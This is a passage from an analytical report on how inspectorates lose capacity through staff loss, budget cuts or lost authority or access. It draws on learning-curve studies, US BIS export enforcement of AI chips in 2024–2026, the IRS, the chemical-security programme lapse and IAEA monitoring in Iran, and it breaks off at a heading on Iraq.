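This is the same stock model, with ships in place of trained inspectors. Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, reports an estimated loss of 15% to 25% of experience a month. At that rate, a shipyard that stopped building would have 3% to 14% of its experience left after a year.

In a later study, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to primary sources in the National Archives, which let him control for changes in the mix of ships. He concluded that the rate of forgetting was much smaller than researchers had reported and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3% to 6% a month and infers that a shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but that is true only at 6%, since at 3% it would take almost two years.

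Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* applies the same equation to the hours of labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. As workers gained practice, the hours fell to 226,000 for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had needed. Then they rose again, although Lockheed was still building planes. An ordinary learning curve can't explain the rise, because it assumes that experience never shrinks. But Lockheed's output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and slow years usually bring layoffs. When Benkard allowed experience to decay, the unexplained variation (the sum of squared errors) fell by more than three-quarters.

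Benkard estimates that 96% of experience survives each month, so an aircraft factory that stopped for a year would keep 61% of its experience. In his model, doubling experience cuts the labour needed for a plane by 35% to 40%. This implies that a factory that lost 39% of its experience would need roughly 36% to 44% more labour for its next plane.

Union rules probably made the loss worse. In a layoff, senior aircraft workers could take the jobs of junior ones, and they could move up when a better post opened. A single opening could affect as many as ten positions, so many people had to learn new tasks even if few left. A regulator with strict seniority rules could have the same problem.

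The economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski dispute Benkard's explanation. Two of them had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) reports that the three compared costs before and after strikes at both companies and found only small, brief increases. They then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, which airlines may want repaired with parts from unfinished planes. The model matched McDonnell Douglas's costs very well and left a much smaller role for forgetting at Lockheed.

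Their criticism weakens Benkard's estimate but doesn't refute it. They had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used a proxy. Benkard had already considered a strike in late 1977, but labour hours didn't reach their second peak until March 1980. A strike is also a mild test of forgetting, because managers keep working on the production line and the workers usually come back. An inspectorate that has frozen hiring for two years can't expect its former staff to return.

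Both disputes show how hard it is to separate forgetting from everything else that goes wrong when production changes. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* uses a laboratory experiment because other variables easily confound field data. Watkins, in *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies*, re-examined data on land-based weapon systems and couldn't confirm that knowledge decays.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

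A regulator can protect its explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, by writing it down. Written records don't capture tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, takes these definitions from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building them. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A later generation could build them again, but would partly have to reinvent them instead of copying the old designs. According to The Independent's account of the argument, people without this knowledge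 fail at first, then learn slowly and painfully, if at all.

The loss of tacit knowledge is useful for disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes it in the "unmaking" of a weapons complex, which would make disarmament harder to reverse. An inspectorate wants to prevent the same loss among its own staff.

It isn't clear how much of an inspector's knowledge is tacit. Some of it can be written down. Epoch AI's researchers mistook condensers for cooling towers and explained the error in their published methodology, where new analysts can read about it. A manual can also explain how to compare serial numbers and draw a random sample. It is harder to write down why a job log looks too regular to be genuine, or when to challenge a host's excuse for a locked room. Recruits probably learn these things best by going on visits with an experienced inspector.

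If recruits have to learn alongside veterans, the number an inspectorate can train depends on how many veterans it still has. The invented inspectorate has 156 inspectors for its 120 trainees at the low point, so each trainee can accompany a veteran. If the freeze had lasted four years instead of two, it would have had about 100 inspectors for the same 120 trainees, and would have had to take fewer recruits or let some learn without a veteran. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument doesn't include a rate of loss, so it can't be used to estimate how long a freeze an inspectorate could survive. But it suggests that recovery gets slower as the number of veterans falls, an effect the stock model leaves out.

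### How far the evidence carries over to inspectors

Like an inspectorate, shipyards and aircraft factories hold much of their experience in their workers, but their work is quite different. An architectural engineering firm may be a closer comparison, because its staff handle separate projects, apply professional judgement and leave written records. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* examined seven years of projects at one such firm and found virtually no loss of knowledge. That is encouraging, but one firm that kept working on projects is weak evidence of what happens to an organisation that has stopped hiring or can't do its job.

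*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet's study of ambulance companies, found that the companies lost skill both when people left and when people got out of practice, and that turnover had twice the effect. Ambulance crews, like inspectors, do skilled work in small teams at places they don't control. If the same ratio held in an inspectorate, keeping experienced people would matter more than refresher courses. There is less evidence from government, but *Organizational Memory Loss* mentions a 2025 study of federal IT projects in 94 US agencies, which found that turnover significantly disrupted results.

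The factory estimates also fit a hiring freeze poorly. Benkard's 39% is the share of experience a firm would lose in a year if it built nothing, whereas the inspectors who remain during a freeze still make visits and keep learning. The figure already includes the loss from workers who left, so adding it to the 20% who leave the hypothetical inspectorate would count some of the loss twice. Losing access or authority is more like stopping a production line, because the whole inspectorate is idle. If it lost experience as quickly as Lockheed did in Benkard's model, its first visits after a year would need roughly 40% more labour.

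New hardware could make inspectors' skills decay faster than factory workers' did. Lockheed avoided major changes to its production process, but Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the tasks for a shorter version of the L-1011, built on the same production line, overlapped with those for the older models. If a new generation of chips arrived every two years and 70% of an inspector's skills carried over to it, inspectors would lose about 16% of their relevant skills a year without retraining, even if none of them left. The two-year interval is invented. Counting chips may hardly change from one generation to the next, so the loss would fall mainly on the engineers who check workloads.

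Lockheed could see that it was losing skill because each plane took more hours to build. When an out-of-practice inspector overlooks a second building, the visit takes no longer and the report looks the same as before. The regulator could measure the loss by hiding a discrepancy at a practice site and counting how many teams find it, but it would have to start before the cuts to have a baseline.

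A regulator is probably most at risk of losing the skills it rarely uses. CIMSEC's *Design, Decide, Forget* points out that the US Navy often designs a major ship class only once every 20 or 30 years, so most people who work on a new class had no direct role in the last one. A compute inspectorate might count chips every week but contest a large developer's figures in court only once every several years. If 20% of its staff left each year, only about a third of the people who worked on one such case would still be there if another came up five years later.

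## US chip export enforcement since 2024

BIS, which has lost many experienced people since 2024, is the closest real example of a compute regulator losing capacity. But it also controls other goods, such as radars and firearms, and most of its published figures don't separate AI chips from the rest.

### What auditors found in 2025

*Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), mostly covers the years before those losses, when BIS was growing. Between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 and its budget grew by 52% after inflation. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American computer and telecoms supply chains, which is separate from export controls. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. The side of the bureau that writes rules and issues licences gained only one position,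 reaching 218, although it processed 37,943 applications in 2023, 53% more than ten years earlier.

BIS couldn't show GAO how many people it needed. In 2016 it had measured how long each of its tasks took and used the results to recommend how it should grow between fiscal 2018 and 2022. GAO found no mention of this plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials couldn't confirm how BIS had used it since then, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

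Another assessment by the bureau, in March 2024, found that it needed more enforcement staff and technical experts. The bureau told GAO that it had based the numbers on a staffing model, but didn't share the model. Officials also said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. That is understandable, but without longer-term plans it is hard for them to tell Congress what effect a budget cut would have.

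Instead, BIS offered counts of its activities, such as the 1,509 end-use checks it made in 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013. In these checks, officials confirm that a controlled item is where its buyer said it would be and that the buyer is using it as declared. GAO objected that such counts leave out how long the work takes, so a bureau could raise them by spending less time on each check.

GAO also found that the departments of Defense, Energy and State, which help review licence applications, have limited access to BIS's reports on the reliability of foreign buyers. BIS keeps the reports on a classified website that few of those departments' staff can open, and Energy officials said they don't always know that a report exists. Reviewers have sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start a formal dispute, because everyone then gets more information. The Commerce Department accepted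 all of GAO's recommendations, including one for a long-term workforce plan.

### Who left and what slowed down

A Bloomberg analysis found that the bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024. The percentage fits the audit, which found 52 of the 585 positions vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, since 101 is 19% of the 533 that were filled. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left over 18 months, including experts in semiconductors and export enforcement, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The two figures are compatible if about half of those who left were specialists. The Commerce Department didn't respond to CBS's request for comment.

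Some of the best-known departures from BIS were from jobs that had little to do with chips. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) cites a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the administration had pushed out two key BIS officials. Both worked in the supply-chain office, whose rules cover things like Chinese technology in connected cars.

Licensing has slowed considerably. In a letter of 29 July, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the average application took 62 days in 2025, compared with 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications, about 20% fewer than in 2023. These figures allow a rough estimate of the queue:

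applications in progress = applications processed per day × days each one takes

The estimated queue grew by nearly a third, from about 3,950 applications in 2023 (104 × 38) to about 5,200 in 2025 (84 × 62). Some exporters reportedly complained that BIS was holding applications indefinitely, and the estimate leaves out any such applications.

Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and an opponent of the administration, and her letter is advocacy. Much of her data comes from the bureau's own annual reports, but other claims rest on press reports that cite anonymous sources. Her figure of "roughly 20%" for staff departures covers the whole Commerce Department, though it is close to Bloomberg's figure for BIS.

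Longer queues could result from having fewer staff or from slow review by senior officials. Warren cites reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has held up applications while he reviews large numbers of documents himself. If so, hiring more licensing officers wouldn't help much. The number of applications companies submit may also have changed, which would affect how many BIS processes. Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many employees had left.

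### The Entity List and Megaspeed

Foreign companies on the Entity List can't receive controlled American technology without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The bureau and other departments run the process for adding names. BIS added 465 in 2023 and 142 in fiscal 2025. Warren wrote in late July that it had added none since 9 October 2025.

One of her questions contradicts this by asking why there had been "only four additions" in 2026. The question probably confuses additions with notices, because she writes elsewhere in the letter that BIS had published four notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. She also cites reports that officials had flagged more than 100 companies as security risks without getting them listed. In one place she says BIS refused to list them, and in another that the Trump administration blocked BIS from doing so.

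Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to add a company to the Entity List. Commerce officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 while monitoring for diverted chips, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list the following month, and BIS added it to the Entity List 17 months after that, on 23 November 2026. Most of these dates are the government's own account, from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises.

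BIS announced the listing in late November, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay in listing Megaspeed. He said that Treasury, the departments of War and State, and the US Trade Representative had all supported the listing, but "Commerce has the pen". Bessent has reportedly been at odds with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for some time, so his account isn't neutral. Trump later backed Lutnick. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would force Commerce to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

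The listing also includes six other companies in Southeast Asia, among them Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In 2024 Apex lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its whole business as security, according to a Financial Times report cited in Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal means to defend itself. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Singapore is continuing its own.

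Lawyers and former officials disagree about what the listing does. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, points out that BIS left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a ban to foreign-made goods containing American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so McGuire thinks the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy them. BIS says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

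Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* mostly supports BIS. A separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide, and the listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. The omission may still leave a gap for less powerful chips. McGuire suggests that it could be a mistake or a deliberate choice. A mistake might be a sign of lost expertise, but nobody has shown which it was.

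### The November rule

BIS announced its remote access rule on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Lawyers at the firm Wiley describe the rule as "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), which suggests that exporters had expected something like it for a while.

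The rule formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS says it never enforced. Warren had complained in July that BIS had dropped the Diffusion Rule without replacing it. She also criticised a decision to let G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, receive advanced chips without a licence.

The new rule gives a smaller licensing staff more work, including reviewing shipments to five more countries. Data-centre operators that already serve customers covered by the remote-access limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA. That gives them until about 17 February 2027. If BIS takes 62 days to decide, its average in 2025, an operator would have to apply by about 17 December to get an answer in time.

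Licensing officers may also need longer for these applications than for ordinary ones because they must consider who directly or indirectly owns a data centre's customers. The Commerce Department has promised to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions or Entity List additions, but only after evidence has been collected.

### Agents on guard duty

On 24 November, The Atlantic reported that the Commerce Department had moved BIS agents to Lutnick's personal security detail after some of his regular guards quit. Five people familiar with the arrangement told the magazine that the agents travelled on Lutnick's private jet and guarded his homes. RedState, a conservative website, and the left-leaning Raw Story's *Lutnick's 'completely inappropriate' move put chip-smuggling cops on security duty* (2026) describe the report in much the same way. Current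 and former officials objected that the agents were investigators with no training in protecting people.

The department confirmed temporarily assigning some agents to protective duties, according to International Business Times' *Lutnick Pulled Agents From US AI Chip Security* (2026). An official said Lutnick was facing the most credible threats in the department's history. The department also said it had increased the number of BIS agents, but gave no figures.

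Two former officials told The Atlantic that the detail usually had three or four agents at a time. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, so this was about 2% of them. It isn't clear how long the arrangement lasted or whether it delayed any chip-smuggling case. The episode is better evidence of the department's priorities than of a large loss of capacity.

Over the summer, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS hadn't done enough to stop American goods from reaching China, Hong Kong, Belarus and Russia, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed*. On 20 November, the inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced computing chips. Lutnick has also agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee in December, according to The Blaze's *Embattled Commerce Secretary Lutnick joins Trump on trip to China* (2026).

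### Record penalties

The department can cite rising penalties as evidence that enforcement has become stronger. Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to the bureau's annual report, as summarised in Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Administrative penalties rose from about $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution from about $6 million to $216 million. Indictments and arrests increased from 112 to 162.

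Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that many businesses used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business", but that this had changed dramatically. He said administrative penalties had already doubled from the previous year, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

Lawyers who advise exporters also describe active enforcement. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) warns companies about "how aggressively the agency is policing" exports to China, and says this extends to technical mistakes in calculations and record-keeping. Law firms have a commercial reason to stress the risk, but they also see the letters and subpoenas their clients receive.

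The annual penalty total depends heavily on a few cases. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025. Without that case, the total would have been about $13 million, slightly more than in 2024. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, more than twice the 2025 administrative total.

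Other evidence suggests that BIS is punishing fewer companies. After Lutnick took office, the annual pace of public export penalties fell to about half its 2023–24 rate, according to figures from the trade publication The Export Practitioner, cited in The Atlantic and repeated by Raw Story. Fewer penalties can still bring in much more money if some of the cases are very large.

Penalties also arrive long after the breach. Applied Materials' alleged violations took place between March 2021 and June 2022, and the settlement came more than three and a half years after the last one. Some employees who have since left BIS may have helped to build such cases. If future cases take as long, BIS's failure to investigate some breaches in 2025 might not reduce penalties until about 2029. In the stock model, penalties partly measure the capacity a regulator had several years earlier.

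Meanwhile, BIS is doing less to help companies follow the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach have slowed, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry. This could lead to more accidental violations, which would add to investigators' caseload.

### Too few people or too little will

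The table compares the latest annual figures with earlier ones. Some are for calendar years and others for fiscal years, so small differences don't mean much.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 37,943 (2023) | 30,500 (2025) | −20% |
| Average licensing time | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) | +63% |
| Entity List additions | 465 (2023) | 142 (fiscal 2025) | −69% |
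| End-use checks | 1,509 (2023) | 1,840 (fiscal 2025) | +22% |
| Indictments and arrests | 112 (2024) | 162 (2025) | +45% |
| Penalties | $16 million (2024) | $324 million (2025) | About 20 times as much |

The loss of licensing staff probably explains part of the licensing delay. BIS had added almost no licensing staff during a decade of rising demand, so it had little spare capacity to process licences when people began to leave. But the published numbers don't show how many of the 101 employees BIS lost worked on licences, and Kessler's personal reviews could account for much of the delay.

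Evidence of a decline in enforcement staff is weaker. Former officials say experienced people have left, but BIS made more end-use checks in fiscal 2025 than in 2023, and indictments and arrests rose. Kessler has said that BIS investigators have more work than they can handle, and David Peters, who heads export enforcement, told Congress in February that resources were "spread thin" (The Hans India, *US vows tougher export control enforcement*). Both men were asking for money at the time. Their claims could also be true if the workforce has grown, but more slowly than its caseload.

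Unwillingness to act best explains why BIS added no companies to the Entity List for more than nine months. If BIS lost a fifth of its staff, it might add a fifth fewer companies, but that wouldn't explain adding none. If the reports about the 100 flagged companies are right, officials had already done much of the work. In the Megaspeed case, the government had known enough to investigate since 2024. The new rule and the listing both appeared within two weeks of Huang's resignation, too soon for BIS to have recruited and trained anyone. The Treasury and the National Security Council may have helped draft the rule.

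The evidence doesn't show who was unwilling. The Atlantic's sources say that Lutnick and his team put commercial interests above national security with Trump's approval, but other administration officials reportedly complained that Lutnick hesitated to carry out Trump's orders. BIS also wasn't lenient with every company. It reports granting only 16 new licences to firms on the Entity List in the last three quarters of fiscal 2025.

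An agency that lacks the will to enforce can also lose staff. One former official described "an inexplicable refusal to use the tools at their disposal" over the past year. Investigators who see their cases stall have good reason to leave, and a later secretary who wanted to act would have to replace those who left. Political decisions have limited the use of capable staff at both BIS and CAISI.

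### The 2027 budget request

The administration has asked Congress for about $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Enforcement would get 370 more positions and $301 million of that money, up from $122 million. The new positions include 290 agents and 23 support specialists, who would cost nearly $152 million, according to Morning Honey's *Howard Lutnick reportedly used agents meant to stop AI-chip smuggling to China*. That works out to about $485,000 for each of those 313 positions.

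Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Mollenkamp, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*). In fiscal 2025, enforcement cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But much of that money came from a few large cases, so another 290 agents wouldn't necessarily bring in as much per person. Peters argues that the maximum fines are too low. They are twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, compared with up to $1.2 million per violation for military exports.

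BIS has fewer than 200 agents, so if it hired all 290 recruits at once, they would outnumber the experienced agents available to train them. RedState argues that lawmakers should first find out how many agents the department diverted and whether any investigations suffered.

The request is mainly for investigators, but BIS also has few people abroad to check where chips have gone. RedState reports that it has about a dozen agents overseas. BIS says officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of its 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. If a dozen people made all of these, each did about 135 in 240 working days, which leaves less than two days per check, including travel and paperwork. Either the checks are quick or there are more than a dozen officers. Two days might be enough to confirm that a few servers are in the right building, but not to count the chips in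 a large data centre and examine its logs.

Congress has recently provided less money than the administration requested. For fiscal 2026, Peters described a proposed increase of 123%. If this referred to enforcement, its budget would have risen from $87 million to about $194 million, but the 2027 request uses a baseline of $122 million. Spending for 2027 was still unsettled in early December, and a stopgap law would probably keep enforcement near $122 million into the new year, when the first applications under the November rule come due.

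## Other inspectorates that lost money, authority or access

BIS's losses are too recent to show how a regulator recovers, but other inspectorates have had longer to recover or fail. The US tax service lost money and then staff, the US chemical-security programme lost the law it enforced, and the IAEA lost access to most of Iran's nuclear sites. UN weapons inspectors lost access to Iraq for almost four years, then returned within weeks of getting permission.

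### Money: the US tax service

The Congressional Budget Office calculated that Congress cut the budget of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by about 20% after inflation between 2010 and 2018, and that the agency's enforcement money and staff fell by about 30%. The audit rate fell much further. The Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the IRS had audited about 0.9% of individual income tax returns for 2010 but only 0.25% of those for 2019.

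The audit rate dropped most for people with incomes of $200,000 or more. Auditing them is often complicated and needs experienced staff, whereas computers can do much of the work on simpler returns. A compute inspectorate under the same pressure might keep counting chips and cut back on workload checks.

Unlike most regulators, the IRS can measure the return on enforcement in dollars. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an extra $20 billion over ten years would bring in $61 billion, or about three dollars for each dollar spent. Another $20 billion would bring in only $42 billion more, because the IRS would pursue the most promising cases first. By the same logic, a budget cut could lose less than three dollars for each dollar saved if managers dropped the least productive audits. But the steep fall in audits of high incomes suggests that managers couldn't freely choose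 which audits to drop.

In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act gave the IRS about $80 billion over ten years, but Congress had taken back roughly half of it by March 2025. The number of staff examining returns and collecting debts rose from 20,098 at the end of fiscal 2023 to 27,217 a year later, then fell to 17,517 by 10 January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

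Most of the employees who left the IRS in 2025 took buyouts. FedScoop reports that the agency's workforce shrank from roughly 103,000 to 77,428 by May of that year, with fewer than 300 formal layoffs. Employees therefore largely chose for themselves whether to leave. About 8,600 of those who left had at least 21 years of service, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Over the year to January 2026, 31,273 people left the IRS, including 3,864 revenue agents, who audit the finances of people and businesses (Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*). TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, puts the loss at about a third of all revenue agents. That is faster than in the invented inspectorate with a hiring freeze, which lost a fifth of its inspectors each year. By January, the IRS had hired about 2,000 people to fill some of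 the vacancies.

Taxpayers paid 13.2% more in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2023, even though TIGTA found signs of weaker enforcement, Journal of Accountancy reports. Employers withhold tax from wages whether or not anyone audits them, so total revenue is a poor measure of how many cheats the IRS catches. A compute regulator could similarly misjudge how well it was working if it went by the number of declarations companies sent in.

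### Authority: chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal programme that began in 2007, were meant to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Security* reports that they covered about 3,200 high-risk plants out of roughly 45,000 that handled hazardous chemicals. These plants had to meet 18 security standards. Inspectors from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were supposed to visit each plant every two years, and the agency could order plants to fix any problems.

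The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme for two years, but the bill stalled in the Senate and the law behind the programme expired on 28 July 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

CISA cancelled its upcoming inspections and told its inspectors not to process reports or deal with emails about the standards. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that about 100 inspectors stayed employed and moved to a voluntary programme. One of them, a union official, doubted they would all keep their jobs if the lapse lasted more than a few months.

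CISA had been making about 160 inspections a month, according to its figures in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). Six months after the lapse, it had missed more than 900. Kelly Murray, who ran chemical security at CISA, said this had put the agency closer to a year behind its targets, 3E reported. At the same rate, the total would reach about 5,900 missed inspections by September 2026, 37 months after the lapse, or nearly two for each high-risk plant.

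CISA also stopped learning about new sites. It estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better security in the first four months (Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*). If 50 more facilities did so every month and none closed, the agency's list of 3,200 would have lacked about 1,850 sites by September 2026, or 37% of the combined total.

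Another part of the programme checked workers' names against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't see. CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month. Over the life of the programme, CISA vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. At that rate of matches, the 333,000 or so names that went unchecked by September 2026 would have included about nine more. The checks had cost about $500,000 a year, according to GAO.

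At the end of September 2024, 14 months after the law expired, CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security, with 96% of posts filled. A year later, after the staff cuts of 2025, it had 52. These figures include analysts and coordinators as well as inspectors, but exclude people on leave until their resignations took effect. For more than a year after the lapse, Congress could have revived the programme with most of its staff still in place. By late 2025, renewing the law would have restored the programme's powers but not the staff it had lost.

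Authorised posts fell only from 224 to 207, so an outsider looking at the organisation chart would have missed almost all of the loss.

CISA also no longer properly maintains the programme's old data on inspections and violations, so GAO's auditors judged them too unreliable to use. Companies told the auditors that they had lost contacts who knew their plants and with whom they could discuss weaknesses without fear of a penalty. One plant's managers said they wouldn't have known whom to call when a campfire spread to their fence, but their contact at CISA had brought in the police, the fire service and the railway company next door.

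It isn't clear how much less secure the plants have become. Owners now decide for themselves which protections to keep, and CISA hadn't assessed the effects of the lapse as of June 2026. The programme was still defunct in September 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security had rejected GAO's recommendation to offer voluntary watchlist checks.

### Access: nuclear inspections in Iran

In Iran, the IAEA lost access without losing its inspectors. The main damage was to continuity of knowledge, which works like bookkeeping. Inspectors start from a verified count and watch what enters and leaves, which lets them calculate the current stock:

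current stock = last verified stock + production − use

If a camera stops, inspectors can still count everything the host shows them, but they can't tell whether the host produced more and stored it elsewhere.

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted extra monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme. Cameras recorded the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, which are parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. By counting these parts, the International Atomic Energy Agency could work out the maximum number of centrifuges that Iran might have built in secret.

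The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its own commitments a year later. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped implementing them altogether. It ended short-notice access to undeclared places and stopped reporting its heavy-water production. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a stopgap that Iran and the agency agreed on. The cameras kept running, and inspectors serviced them every three months. But the recordings stayed in Iran under IAEA seal, and the agency couldn't watch them unless Iran returned to the agreement.

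Sealed recordings can be lost. An incident at a workshop in Karaj in June 2021 damaged some of the monitoring equipment and destroyed data. Inspectors couldn't install new cameras until December, so they couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in between. The agency could no longer recover a complete record, though it could still have checked Iran's declarations against the remaining footage.

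In June 2022 Iran had inspectors remove the extra monitoring equipment: 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. About 40 other cameras stayed because a separate agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The IAEA warned that if the interruption lasted more than three to four weeks, it would need much stricter measures to check Iran's declarations. The limit is presumably that short because a longer gap would let a workshop make more parts unmonitored.

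Twelve weeks later the cameras were still in storage. The IAEA's September *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) said that to repair the gap in monitoring, Iran would have to hand over all its records, and inspectors would have to check them, apply extra measures and establish whether the sealed recordings were complete. Even then, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

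By 2025 the agency no longer described a way to repair the gap in its knowledge. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore". The stopgap had kept a partial recovery possible for over 15 months, but the agency never got to use the recordings for that purpose.

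Inspectors still knew a lot about the uranium itself, because they kept visiting the enrichment plants. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it.

The IAEA stopped inspections on the day of the attack and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. The United States joined the bombing, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency then lost continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material as well. It had not known since 2021 how many centrifuges Iran was making, so it couldn't tell how many might remain outside the bombed plants.

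Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it for the first time the next day. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Inspectors later regained some access. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board adopted a resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. By February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged site except Karun at least once, according to Newsday. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and from then until early June inspectors reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation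 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

The IAEA again inspected only Bushehr in the quarter before its board met in November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The agency says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It aims to detect the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon within one month (IAEA, 2026), but by November 2026 it had gone 17 months without checking Iran's stock.

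The IAEA still buys satellite pictures. Early in 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The pictures couldn't show what the vehicles carried, so the agency asked to go in, and Iran refused.

The four Western governments that pressed Iran in November argued that no technical obstacle prevented inspections and that inspectors had long been ready to return. Iran had argued in February that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". More inspectors or a larger budget wouldn't settle this dispute, in which two of the sides are also at war.

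### How inspectors returned to Iraq

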